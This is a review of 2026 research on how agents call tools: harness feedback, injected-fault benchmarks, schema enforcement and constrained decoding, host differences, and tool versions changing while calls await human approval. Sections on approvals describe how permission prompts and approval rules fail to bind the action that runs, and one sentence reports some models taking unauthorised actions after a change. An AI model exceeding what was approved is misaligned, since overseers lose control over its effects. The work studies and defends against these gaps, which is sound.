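If ambiguous results mislead models, clearer results should help. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, built a harness on this principle. Each shell result lists the command, its status, exit code, output and error text. After a timeout, the result includes any partial output. The harness cuts the middle of long output but keeps the end, where test results tend to appear. If the text to be replaced in an edit occurs more than once, the harness rejects the edit and explains why. After a successful edit, it lists the lines that changed.

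The harness matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. This is weak evidence that clearer feedback in particular raises scores, because the harness also used prompts and tools suited to each model family, and any of these could have contributed.

The same paper describes a repair that allows a more direct comparison. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b initially solved 42% of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, although its published score was 62%. The server that turned the model's text into tool calls sometimes included a formatting marker in the tool's name, and the harness rejected the name as invalid. In one session, the model tried to read a function but couldn't see the stray marker, so it concluded that it had used the tool incorrectly. When its next attempt also failed, it stopped trying to read the function and ran a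 search instead.

Gupta and colleagues changed the server to report an explicit parsing error. The harness then asked the model for a new reply before the damaged call could enter the transcript, and the score rose to 64.64%. The change helped because it kept a misleading message away from the model, so the result doesn't show that models benefit from more detail.

The paper attributes the errors to the server because a corrected server eliminated them. But it also reports that the model, running with a setting that makes its output more random, sometimes put the markers in the wrong place. Under the definition Yang and colleagues use, a marker the model misplaced is the model's mistake, even if a better server would have handled it.

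Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested feedback by injecting faults deliberately. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks in which something goes wrong with a tool but at least one route to the correct answer remains. It uses five kinds of fault:

- **Specification drift:** the tool no longer matches its description.
- **Invocation error:** the tool receives a changed or incomplete version of the call.
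- **Execution failure:** the tool times out or crashes after receiving a valid call.
- **Output drift:** the answer arrives in an unexpected format.
- **Cross-source conflict:** several tools return incomplete or contradictory information.

The best of 12 models solved 51.3% of the tasks. On average, the models solved 58.1% of tasks with output drift but only about 26% with invocation errors. A model can see an oddly formatted answer in the result, but it has to infer that its call changed on the way. After the first failed call, models most often tried the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. The models that retried most were not consistently better or worse than the others.

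The researchers then chose 200 tasks and gave five models a second chance at those they had failed. Ten more rounds raised the scores by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised them by 25.5 to 35.5. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with additional rounds. The models could therefore complete most of the failed tasks once they knew the cause.

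The hints came from people who had planted the fault and knew exactly what it was. A real harness often lacks this information. It can report that a call didn't match the schema, but after a timeout it may be able to report only that the outcome is unknown. The 25.5 to 35.5 points are better read as the benefit of an accurate diagnosis than as the gain to expect from better error messages.

### Where the findings agree and clash

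QuoteBench, ToolBench-X and the gpt-oss repair all suggest that models waste effort or fail when they are wrong about what happened to their call, and that correct information helps capable models considerably. The Qwen2.5 results from Yang and colleagues fit this pattern less well, since those models failed even with an exact description of the damage. This may be partly because the remedy was harder. A hint in ToolBench-X can point to a retry or another tool, while the Qwen2.5 models had to write a command that would survive a damaging parser.

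ToolBench-X and LIMBO conflict on retries. ToolBench-X treats a limited number of retries as a proper response to a timeout and scores the final answer. This suits tools that only look up information, but in LIMBO, retrying can send a second email or trigger a second deployment. When Li added automatic retries to the software around the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Training a model to do well on ToolBench-X could therefore make it worse at LIMBO.

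The choice of harness matters most where harnesses differ in how they deliver calls or report results. In QuoteBench, adding a parser eliminated most of the models' passes. In LIMBO, switching between harnesses made almost no difference to duplicates, but those harnesses all passed structured calls to the same simulated services, so they had little opportunity to alter a call.

Most of these experiments use short, constructed tasks, usually with planted faults, although the gpt-oss errors arose in ordinary benchmark runs. QuoteBench allows one command, RetryBench one decision, and LIMBO's basic setup up to 40 tool calls. In a session lasting hours, an agent might find and undo a duplicate later. It might also lose the evidence when the harness shortens its history, as happened to the Codex agent that forgot its own edits. A test that gave agents the same fault early in a long session, with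 a vague result in some runs and a precise one in others, would measure how often each happens.

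## Experiments on typed interfaces

In QuoteBench and LIMBO, most problems began after the model had written its call. A typed interface acts earlier, using the tool's schema to restrict what the model can write or what the harness will accept. Researchers have tested how many faulty calls this prevents and whether it makes models reason worse.

### What a schema checks

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a flight-search tool that takes a destination, a departure date and, optionally, a number of passengers from 1 to 10. A schema like this supports five checks:

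| Check | A call that fails |
|---|---|
| Tool name | `find_flights`, when only `search_flights` exists |
| Type | `"passengers": "two"` |
| Required field | no `departure_date` |
| Allowed values | `"passengers": 11` |
| Unknown fields | an extra `"cabin": "economy"` |

JSON Schema, the usual language for these definitions, permits unknown fields unless the developer forbids them. This matters because some newer Claude models invent fields.

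All five checks examine only the text of the call, so they can't establish that an airline flies to the destination or that the user wants to go there.

### Checking afterwards or masking in advance

A harness can prompt the model for valid output and return an error when a call fails. This works with any model, but each retry takes another round and may also fail.

Constrained decoding prevents the invalid call. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software that runs the model works out which tokens could still lead to valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Suppose a simpler flight tool has two required fields:

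```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "departure_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
   "passengers": {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4]}},
 "required": ["departure_date", "passengers"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

If the software also keeps the fields in this order, the mask changes as the model writes (real tokens may cover more or fewer characters):

| Written so far | Allowed next | Examples of masked tokens |
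|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{` | `Sure`, `[` |
| `{"` | `departure_date` | `date`, `cabin` |
| `{"departure_date": "` | a digit | `June`, `next` |
| `{"departure_date": "2027-06-05"` | `,` | `}`, because a required field is missing |
| the same, then `, "passengers": ` | `1`, `2`, `3`, `4` | `"`, `two`, `7` |
| the same, then `2` | `}` | `,`, because no other field may follow |

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule for each token as follows, where *P* is the model's own probability and *Z* is the total probability of all allowed tokens:

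```
P_C(token) = P(token) / Z    if the schema allows the token
P_C(token) = 0               otherwise
```

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to `2`, 0.1 to `4` and 0.3 to an opening quotation mark when it reaches the passenger count. The mask removes the quotation mark, so *Z* is 0.7, and the probabilities of `2` and `4` rise to about 0.86 and 0.14. The output will now be a number, but it can still be the wrong one.

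Masking requires control over how the model generates text, so a harness that uses a remote model depends on the provider to support it. Checking the output afterwards complements masking because it can also enforce rules that the mask doesn't cover, such as requiring the return date to fall after the departure date.

### From free text to strict mode

Early agents often wrote actions as labelled lines of text. LangChain's parser, for example, required flan-t5-xl to label its thought, action and input. In 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, in which developers supply a schema for each tool. Later that year it added JSON mode, which made valid JSON more likely but didn't enforce a particular schema.

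Strict enforcement followed in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a GPT-4 model from June 2023 scored below 40% on the company's own test of complex schemas. Training alone brought a new GPT-4o model to 93%, and adding constrained decoding brought it to 100%. OpenAI credited several open-source projects as inspiration for the feature. It also warned that models could still put wrong values in the fields.

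Developers now turn on the same kind of enforcement for a Claude tool by adding `strict: true` to its definition. *Strict tool use* promises that tool names and arguments will always match, and tells developers they needn't validate calls. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* is more cautious and lists three exceptions:

- Claude may refuse the request, and the refusal takes precedence over the schema.
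- The response may reach its length limit and stop partway through.
- An allowed value may come back with different capital letters. If the schema permits `Conversation topic 3`, Claude may write `Conversation Topic 3`, with no error.

A tool that compares values exactly would reject that last call or handle it wrongly, so developers still need a check after decoding.

Strict mode also covers only part of what a schema can express. Anthropic doesn't support minimum or maximum values for numbers or limits on the length of text, which may be why the flight tool lists every passenger count from 1 to 10. One request can include at most 20 strict tools, with at most 24 optional parameters across them. An agent connected to several MCP servers can easily have more than 20 tools, and Anthropic advises developers to reserve strict mode for the tools where a violation would cause real problems. The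 company's tools for operating a computer or a browser don't accept the setting.

The availability of structured outputs also depends on the host. Amazon's cloud offers Claude through more than one service, and one of them, Amazon Bedrock, supports structured outputs only through an older integration for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models. The Cursor user whose file edits lacked a comma was using Opus 4.7 on Amazon's cloud. If Bedrock served the model, the lack of enforcement might explain why nothing stopped the malformed edits, but the bug report doesn't show whether Cursor had requested strict mode on either host.

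### The Schema First study

OpenAI's scores measure whether output matches a schema, not whether an agent gets more done. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tried to measure both. Their March 2026 study compares three ways of presenting the same tools:

- **Prose:** ordinary documentation, with descriptions and examples.
- **Schema:** a strict JSON Schema for each tool.
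- **Schema with diagnostics:** the same schemas, plus error messages that identify the faulty field and what the tool expected there.

The prose and the schemas came from a single definition of each tool, so every version contained the same rules. Otherwise, a model might do better with a schema simply because the schema contained more information.

The agent had to diagnose and repair faults in a small simulated software system. It could search logs, look up performance figures, read files, run tests and change code. There were eight tasks, and the agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps for each. The only model tested was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Three repetitions of every combination gave 288 runs. The researchers excluded 12 runs, all on the same code-repair task, because the model timed out, and scored the other 276.

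Sigdel and Baral distinguish a well-formed tool call from one that can run. A request to read `config/server.yaml` is well formed if the tool takes a path and the path is text, but it can run only if the file exists. A call may pass both tests and still be useless, for example if the agent reads the same file for the fourth time. To count these cases, Sigdel and Baral listed acceptable sequences of calls for each task and marked any valid call that did not fit any of them as "semantic misuse".

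| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Well-formed calls that couldn't run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schemas reduced malformed calls by 31%, but the agent never completed a task. Only well-formed calls can count as semantic misuse, so the rise in semantic misuse doesn't mean that schemas made the model's choices worse. The three kinds of failure add up to 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, and the average step limit was 7. Almost every step seems to have failed in some way under all three interfaces. With schemas, more of the failures were valid calls that achieved nothing.

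The detailed error messages didn't change any of these averages. This is weak evidence against such messages in general, since a model this small may be unable to use them. The study also can't show whether schemas help an agent finish its work, because no version of the agent finished anything. Sigdel and Baral acknowledge this and limit their claims to the kinds of error they observed.

In the schema conditions, the model read the schema, wrote calls without constrained decoding and received an error if it broke a rule, which is why it still averaged 3.72 malformed calls. Constrained decoding could have eliminated most of those, but the model would still have had to choose useful calls.

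### The same model on different hosts

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same one. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found that tool calls worked much better on some of these services than on others. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sent 4,000 requests to each host and checked every resulting tool call against its schema. These are some of the shares that passed in November 2025:

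| Host or software | Kimi K2-0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.91% |
| Chutes | 96.70% | 83.05% |
| vLLM | 76.00% | 87.22% |
| SGLang | 73.13% | 95.52% |
| Together | 71.96% | 84.63% |

(vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs for running models, which Moonshot tested directly.)

On the worst host for K2-0905, 28% of tool calls were malformed. The results don't support a general ranking of hosts, since DeepInfra was perfect with one model and failed 13% of the time with the other. Moonshot has an interest in the comparison because it sells its own service, but it has published half of the requests so that others can repeat the test.

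A host can also pass the schema check while calling tools at the wrong times. Moonshot measured whether each host called a tool on the same requests as the official service, combining missed and unnecessary calls into one score. For K2-0905, repeated runs of the official service scored about 84% against each other, so Moonshot treats any score above 80% as acceptable. Groq scored 69.52%, even though all 1,042 of its calls passed the schema check.

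vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces how one of these gaps arose. In the first test, K2-0905 on vLLM produced 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The investigation found three faults:

1. vLLM left out a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the model's prompt template then printed the list's code into the prompt.
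3. Some old conversations contained call identifiers in an unfamiliar format. The model copied the format, and vLLM's parser discarded the whole call.

The first two faults damaged the prompt before the model wrote anything. The third affects the model's output, where the parser drops a valid request because of its label.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the model made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 were valid. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service prevents these calls with constrained decoding, which vLLM didn't apply to them at the time. The service's perfect score is partly a result of constrained decoding, so a host could run the same weights correctly and still score lower. Several other hosts scored between 71% and 74% on K2-0905, close to vLLM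 and SGLang. They may have been running similar software without constrained decoding, but Moonshot doesn't report what each host used.

These scores are a year old, and hosts may have fixed the faults since. But Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied the later Kimi K2.6, still described differences between third-party hosts and the company's own service as "widespread". Hosts also differ in the errors they return. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, describe how a nominally compatible service can return an incorrect status code or an empty error message, which leaves the agent with an ambiguous result.

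Changing the model can cause similar trouble on a single host, because models write tool calls in different formats. Red Hat gives the example of a parser that expects an `arguments` field when the new model writes `parameters`. The parser may pass an empty set of values to the tool, which runs with the wrong input and reports no error.

### Whether tight formats harm reasoning

Fewer malformed calls might not justify strict formats if those formats made models less intelligent. The best-known evidence for this objection comes from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, on reasoning problems in free text and in formats such as JSON. Scores generally fell as the format became stricter, though some classification scores rose, perhaps because the format ruled out irrelevant answers.

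Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working anything out. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with the newer schema enforcement. It scored 91.71% on school mathematics with the schema and 94.57% in free text, but on the last-letter task it scored 86.07% with the schema and 83.11% in free text.

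*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking tokens. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% in free text. Asking for a format lowered this to 57.3%, and masking lowered it further to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request. Letting the model think first, or answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step, recovered most of the loss.

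Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, had a serious problem when masking enforced a format other than JSON. With enforced XML, its score on competition mathematics fell by 59 percentage points, because it produced valid output but filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON.

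In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues went further and argued that masking can't reduce accuracy in a fair comparison. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer. Let *P(Y\*)* be the probability that it writes the correct answer in the correct format, and let *Z\** be the product of the *Z* values at each token of that answer. With masking, the probability becomes

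```
P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / Z*
```

Since *Z\** is never more than 1, masking can't lower the probability of *Y\**. If *P(Y\*)* is 0.60 and *Z\** is 0.90, masking raises the probability to about 0.67. Tests on open-weight models agreed. For example, restricting the last-letter answer to exactly four letters raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B from 60.7% to 66.1% with the same prompt and reasoning.

The proof is sound, but it holds only if the schema permits the correct answer and the reasoning is the same in both cases. If the model reasons inside a JSON field, the mask can change the reasoning too, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect is then uncertain. They also count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure. Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers before scoring, so masking had less room to improve scores in their tests. This difference in scoring may explain much of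 the disagreement over the small effect of masking. Both papers find that the larger loss comes from the prompt.

A tool call that cannot be parsed fails, so the stricter scoring is closer to practice. Current agents can also reason before they write a call, and Anthropic leaves Claude's thinking unconstrained. The objection therefore seems weak for recent commercial models, although Lee and colleagues caution against extending their results to function calling. The objection is stronger for small models that run without a thinking step. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) uses the phrase "wrong answer, valid schema" to describe the worrying outcome for models below three billion parameters.

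Direct evidence on tool calls is mixed. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), average accuracy across ten models rose from 69.1% to 87.5% when the models requested tools in plain language instead of JSON. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of any masking by the providers. A plain-language request also needs a parser, which can introduce errors.

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports evidence to the contrary. It tested models that fill in a passage in varying order rather than from left to right. When one of these models, Dream-7B, sampled tokens with more randomness, its accuracy on a function-calling test fell from 63.9% to 22.3%. Constrained decoding recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the model could often identify the right call but couldn't format it reliably.

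### A valid call with the wrong date

A user in London asks an agent to find a flight to Tokyo for two people on 5/6/2027, meaning 5 June. The model reads the date in the American order and writes:

```
{"destination": "Tokyo",
 "departure_date": "2027-05-06",
 "passengers": 2}
```

This call passes all five checks. Constrained decoding would allow it, since 6 May and 5 June are both valid dates. The call can also run, because airlines fly to Tokyo on both days, and every hop may deliver it as written. If the agent then books one of the flights, the user gets tickets for the wrong month and no program reports an error.

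A stricter date format wouldn't help, because the model misunderstood the date before it started writing the call. The harness could show the user "Thursday 6 May 2027" before booking, which would make the mistake easy to spot. Similarly, a schema can limit an email tool to addresses in the user's contacts, but if two contacts are named Alex, the model can still choose the wrong one. A schema also can't protect a call that leaves out an optional field if the tool's default has changed since the model read the description.

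## Experiments on approvals when the tool changes before the call runs

A tool's defaults can change while a call is waiting for approval. Kim and Kang ran the most detailed experiments on this problem in September 2026. Their main example is the GitHub server, which makes new repositories public by default in an older release and private in a newer one.

### A valid call with a new meaning

Suppose a model reads the description from version 1.4, which GitHub (2026) published on 17 June. To request a private repository, the model needs to write only a name:

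```
{"name": "project-x"}
```

If an operator rolls the server back to version 1.3 while the call waits for approval, the call still passes every schema check, but the older code fills in the missing `private` field differently:

| Arguments | Version 1.4 creates | Version 1.3 creates |
|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "project-x"}` | a private repository | a public repository |
| `{"name": "project-x", "private": true}` | a private repository | a private repository |

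Kim and Kang found the same pattern in Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud. One beta release turns off public network access to a new resource unless the call enables it, while the previous release turned it on by default.

A harness could compare the tool description the model read with the current one. This would catch the GitHub rollback, because the two descriptions differ, but it would miss a change in the code behind an unchanged description. DBHub, a server that gives agents access to databases, had such a change between versions 0.22.2 and 0.22.6. The relevant descriptions were identical, but in all five paired runs in read-only mode, the older version let a particular call modify the database and the newer one refused the same call.

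A call can also change meaning because it reaches a different session. In all three runs of a test with a server called OpenClaw, a model asked for the task list of an empty session, but after a reconnection the call went to another session and returned a task from there. The description and arguments had not changed.

### What happens while a call waits

Kim and Kang then tested whether a hosted model and a real harness would allow a call to run with a changed default. They built a tool with an optional recipient. When a call named no recipient, version 1 used one labelled "SAFE" and version 2 used one labelled "PROTECTED". OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol received the version 1 description and wrote a call with no arguments. While Codex waited for permission to run the call, the server switched to version 2 and sent a notice that its tool list had changed.

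Codex kept the call as written. Across four patterns of update, all 12 held calls went to the version 2 recipient. Six control calls, where the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, went to the original recipient. Two controls with strict checking stopped without acting.

This shows that an ordinary permission prompt doesn't protect a call awaiting approval from a changed default. The researchers timed each update to fall during the wait, so the results don't measure how often this happens.

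In some deployments, the mismatch can occur without such precise timing. Operators often run several copies of a server and replace them gradually, so old and new versions run together. Kim and Kang placed two copies of each GitHub server version behind a program that distributes requests at random. Every call that was based on the new description but reached an old copy became a request for a public repository. Keeping each session on one copy removed the mismatch. In another setup, a standard rolling update replaced every copy with version 1.3 while calls were waiting. Every waiting call became a request for a public repository, even though the server's address and the tool's name stayed the same.

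A model can reduce the risk by writing out optional fields, as the second row of the table shows, but it can't choose which version receives the call. In a test that relied on prompting alone, the model wrote safe, explicit arguments, but nine of the 16 completed calls reached a different release from the one it had read about. Telling the model to reread the schema didn't help either, since it never caused the harness to request a new tool list in eight trials.

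### How often tools change

Several surveys suggest that changes are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the whole public MCP registry in August 2026. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

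The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so Kraishan couldn't measure how often individual tools changed. A rewritten server description may be harmless, and a tool can change without any new registry entry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools themselves and found that the latest versions of the servers it followed had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

Tools can also change without a new version number. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools' responses drifted, although every recorded server version stayed the same. A harness could run such test calls before trusting a tool. On the final set of responses, *ProbeID*'s check used 416 calls to assess 59 tools and refused four. This approach works much better for tools that look things up than for tools that act, since testing whether `create_repository`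 still makes private repositories would normally mean creating one.

### Formation-consistent dispatch

Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, keeps each call tied to the version of the tool that the model read about. "Formation" is the moment when the model writes the call. A program called a gateway sits between the harness and the tool servers, and the process works as follows:

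1. The gateway gives the harness a signed credential for each tool, identifying the exact version and configuration behind its description. The harness stores the list and shows the model only the ordinary descriptions.
2. When the model writes a call, the harness attaches the credential from that stored list, even if a newer list has since arrived.
3. The harness sets a contract for the call. For `{"name": "project-x"}`, the contract permits one new repository with that name, visible only privately.
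4. The record may also name one successor, another version that a reviewer or an automatic check has already found to stay within the contract. If the call needs approval, the approval can be tied to this whole record.
5. Before the call runs, the gateway checks that the original version is still in service and reserves it in the same step. An operator therefore can't withdraw the version between the check and the reservation.
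6. An operator who wants to retire a version first stops it from accepting new calls. The version counts as retired only after its accepted calls have finished and any unknown outcomes are settled. The successor may then take over.
7. A guard beside the tool checks the version and configuration once more, immediately before the action.

If neither version can run, the call stops, and any required approval starts again with a new call.

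The wait for retirement in step 6 prevents two versions from handling the same work. Kim and Kang compared it with a simpler design that switched to the successor as soon as the original became unreachable. In each of 20 tests where the original still had a call in progress, the simpler design ran the successor, while formation-consistent dispatch refused.

The automatic check in step 4 relies on two inclusions:

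```
actual effects ⊆ S ⊆ C
```

*C* is the contract, and *S* is the set of effects that the checker derives from the successor's source code for this call. In the GitHub example, the checker finds that version 1.3 makes a repository public when `private` is missing. For the call with only a name, *S* includes a public repository, which is outside *C*. For a call with `"private": true`, *S* contains only a private repository, so version 1.3 is acceptable.

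The software verifies that *S* fits within *C*, but it relies on a person to write and review a profile of the tool's code to establish that the real effects fit within *S*. Four profiles handled 29 of 32 releases without changes, and the other three releases needed a person because the code had been reorganised. Kim and Kang chose releases around known changes in behaviour, so this success rate isn't an estimate for servers in general. Each profile covers a single path through one tool's code, which would mean a lot of work for an operator with hundreds of tools.

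### Six waiting calls

The main comparison used six calls that had received approval under GitHub version 1.4. Three set `private` to true and three left it out. The researchers then retired version 1.4, leaving version 1.3, and applied four policies:

| Policy | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls without the field completed | Public repositories requested | New approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
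| Exact pinning: only the original version may run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Refuse the other release for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Approve the other release for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

Exact pinning is just as safe in this test and much simpler, but only the more complex system lets three harmless calls keep their approval. In practice, the number of approvals it preserves depends on how many waiting calls specify their settings and whether someone has written a profile for the tool. The test repeats two kinds of call three times each, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate that number.

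The strict rule about successors can also stop a harmless call. In another test, version 1.5 did exactly what a call written for version 1.4 required. When the record already named version 1.5, the call went through in all three trials. When the same certificate arrived after the model had written the call, the rule stopped the old call in all three, though a newly written one succeeded.

### Approvals that last longer than the tool

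Many approvals cover all future calls to a tool, which gives the tool far more time to change. *SchemaCaps* surveyed eight products that connect to MCP servers or scan them. It could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those six required new approval when a tool began to accept more kinds of call. The code editor VS Code keeps an approval after such a change because it identifies a tool by its name.

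In one real example, version 0.1.34 of the Desktop Commander server had a tool that took a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell. Every old call remained valid, so a conventional compatibility check would pass the update. But the same text can mean different things in different shells, so a rule written for commands in one shell no longer determines what the agent can do.

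Mismatches between approval and action have also occurred in released products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for faults that the developers of three agent products have since fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover the action that ran, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. The advisories can't show how common either problem is, because they cover only faults that someone found and published.

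### An approved commit that grows

Wang studied the first of these problems in Claude Code in September 2026. The study had about 20 runs per class of mismatch, in settings built to make the mismatch possible. Its harmless example is the hook that adds a scratch file to the approved commit, `git commit -m "wip"`.

The scratch file ended up in the commit in nine of 20 runs. The model had not widened the command in any of those nine. In eight of them it used the exact approved text, and in the ninth it added a harmless request to show the project's status.

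In 10 of the other 11 runs, the model tried to commit only the intended source file, and Claude Code blocked the command because it didn't match the approved text. The permission rule therefore blocked the narrower command but allowed the one with the unwanted effect. In the remaining run, the model never tried to commit.

The 45% figure depends on both the model's choice of command and the planted hook, so it is weak evidence about ordinary projects. The runs also weren't fully independent, because Claude Code loaded a summary of an earlier session into each one, which may have influenced what the model tried. Wang tested one model in one harness and describes the paper as a working draft. Wang also tried to repeat the study with Codex's command-line mode but found no approval step there to observe.

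### What an approval token can fix

Wang also built an approval token, a code computed from seven items: the person who gave permission, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope of the permission and its expiry time. A separate program computes the code with a secret key. When a call arrives, the program recomputes the code from the call's own details and refuses the call if no valid token matches.

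To test the token, Wang replayed the recorded tool calls through this check:

| What differed from the approval | Runs with a mismatch, without token | With token |
|---|---|---|
| A different agent used it | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A different session used it | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The call matched an approved pattern but had wider effects | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The approved command had extra effects | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
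| The description left out what the command touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token works when the mismatch appears in one of its seven items. The result for sessions is weaker than it looks because Claude Code's standing rules don't record a session. Wang supplied an invented earlier session for the comparison rather than carrying a real approval from one session to another.

The token can't detect the commit hook because all seven items match. It stopped only one run, in which the model had added the status request, so the text differed from the approved command. In one live test, the token blocked five other Git calls, including harmless requests to inspect the project, but allowed the one commit that contained the scratch file.

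Checking whether the machine had changed since the approval wouldn't help either, because the hook was there from the start. Wang suggests inspecting a project's hooks and scripts before asking for approval, so the person can learn what the command will really do. Nobody has tested this in the study's scenarios, and it would require software that can predict the effects of arbitrary scripts.

### Tying approval to what the person saw

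Payment services face a similar problem. European rules require the code that authorises an online payment to be tied to the amount and the recipient that the payer sees. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this principle to agents.

In one design, a gateway outside the agent's control converts a tool call into a standard record and stores it. The gateway draws the approval card from that record and labels the agent's explanation as untrusted. The person approves on a phone, which signs a fingerprint of the record. The gateway then runs the call from the stored record. If the agent submits different arguments after the approval, the gateway refuses them.

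Existing tools for building agents often lack this link between the approval and the call. Kodathala and colleagues could measure it in eight approval mechanisms. Three tied the approval to the call, one did so partly, and four did not. LangGraph, for example, runs whatever arguments are in the saved session when it resumes. In CrewAI, one hook can approve a call and a later hook can change it. In five of the mechanisms, an approved action ran twice after an earlier saved state was restored and resumed, as could happen during recovery from a crash.

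The researchers also used 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of requests designed to depart from the user's task after reading the agent's description, and 98% after reading the card. They refused 16% of harmless requests after reading the card. Placeholder text in the test, such as `<report placeholder>` where a real report would be, caused most of these refusals, and without those refusals the figure would have been about 2%. No people took part, so the results don't show whether a person would read the card as closely.

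Kodathala and colleagues describe this as approval of an effect, but the gateway derives its record from the call. For `git commit -m "wip"`, a card based on the command wouldn't list the files that a hook adds. For the GitHub call, the card could show the name `project-x` but nothing about privacy, because the call doesn't include it. The contract in formation-consistent dispatch does include the privacy limit, so showing the person that contract could fill this gap.

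Other designs tie approval to the circumstances of the decision. *Guarded Commits* (2026) uses the example of an agent merging its code into a project. GitHub can tie a reviewer's approval to the exact code changes. *Guarded Commits* also ties it to the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the policy and the steps that led to the merge, then checks all of these when the merge happens. Santos-Grueiro likewise proposes that the service carrying out an action should confirm at that moment that the permission is still valid and covers the exact effect. This check doesn't depend on how the model responds. In the same study, telling models promptly about a change prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

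### Showing people the consequence

An exact description of a single call may still leave out what makes the call wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

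Their approval screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It links this statement to the recorded steps that support it. The researchers compared the screen with three simpler ones in a study of 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
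|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Arguments, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens, the log and the new screen, contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures the value of organising those facts. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new screen, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the study can't rule out that the new arrangement made no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with each screen.

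Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than a typical user would see. People who almost never encounter a bad request may pay less attention.

### Stalled calls and repeated prompts

Formation-consistent dispatch adds little computing time. On one machine, it added less than a millisecond to a call. On a system spread over three machines, it added about 10 milliseconds when calls ran one at a time, but with 32 calls at once the system completed useful work at 62.7% of the normal rate. A person who takes 16 to 39 seconds to decide would not notice the delay.

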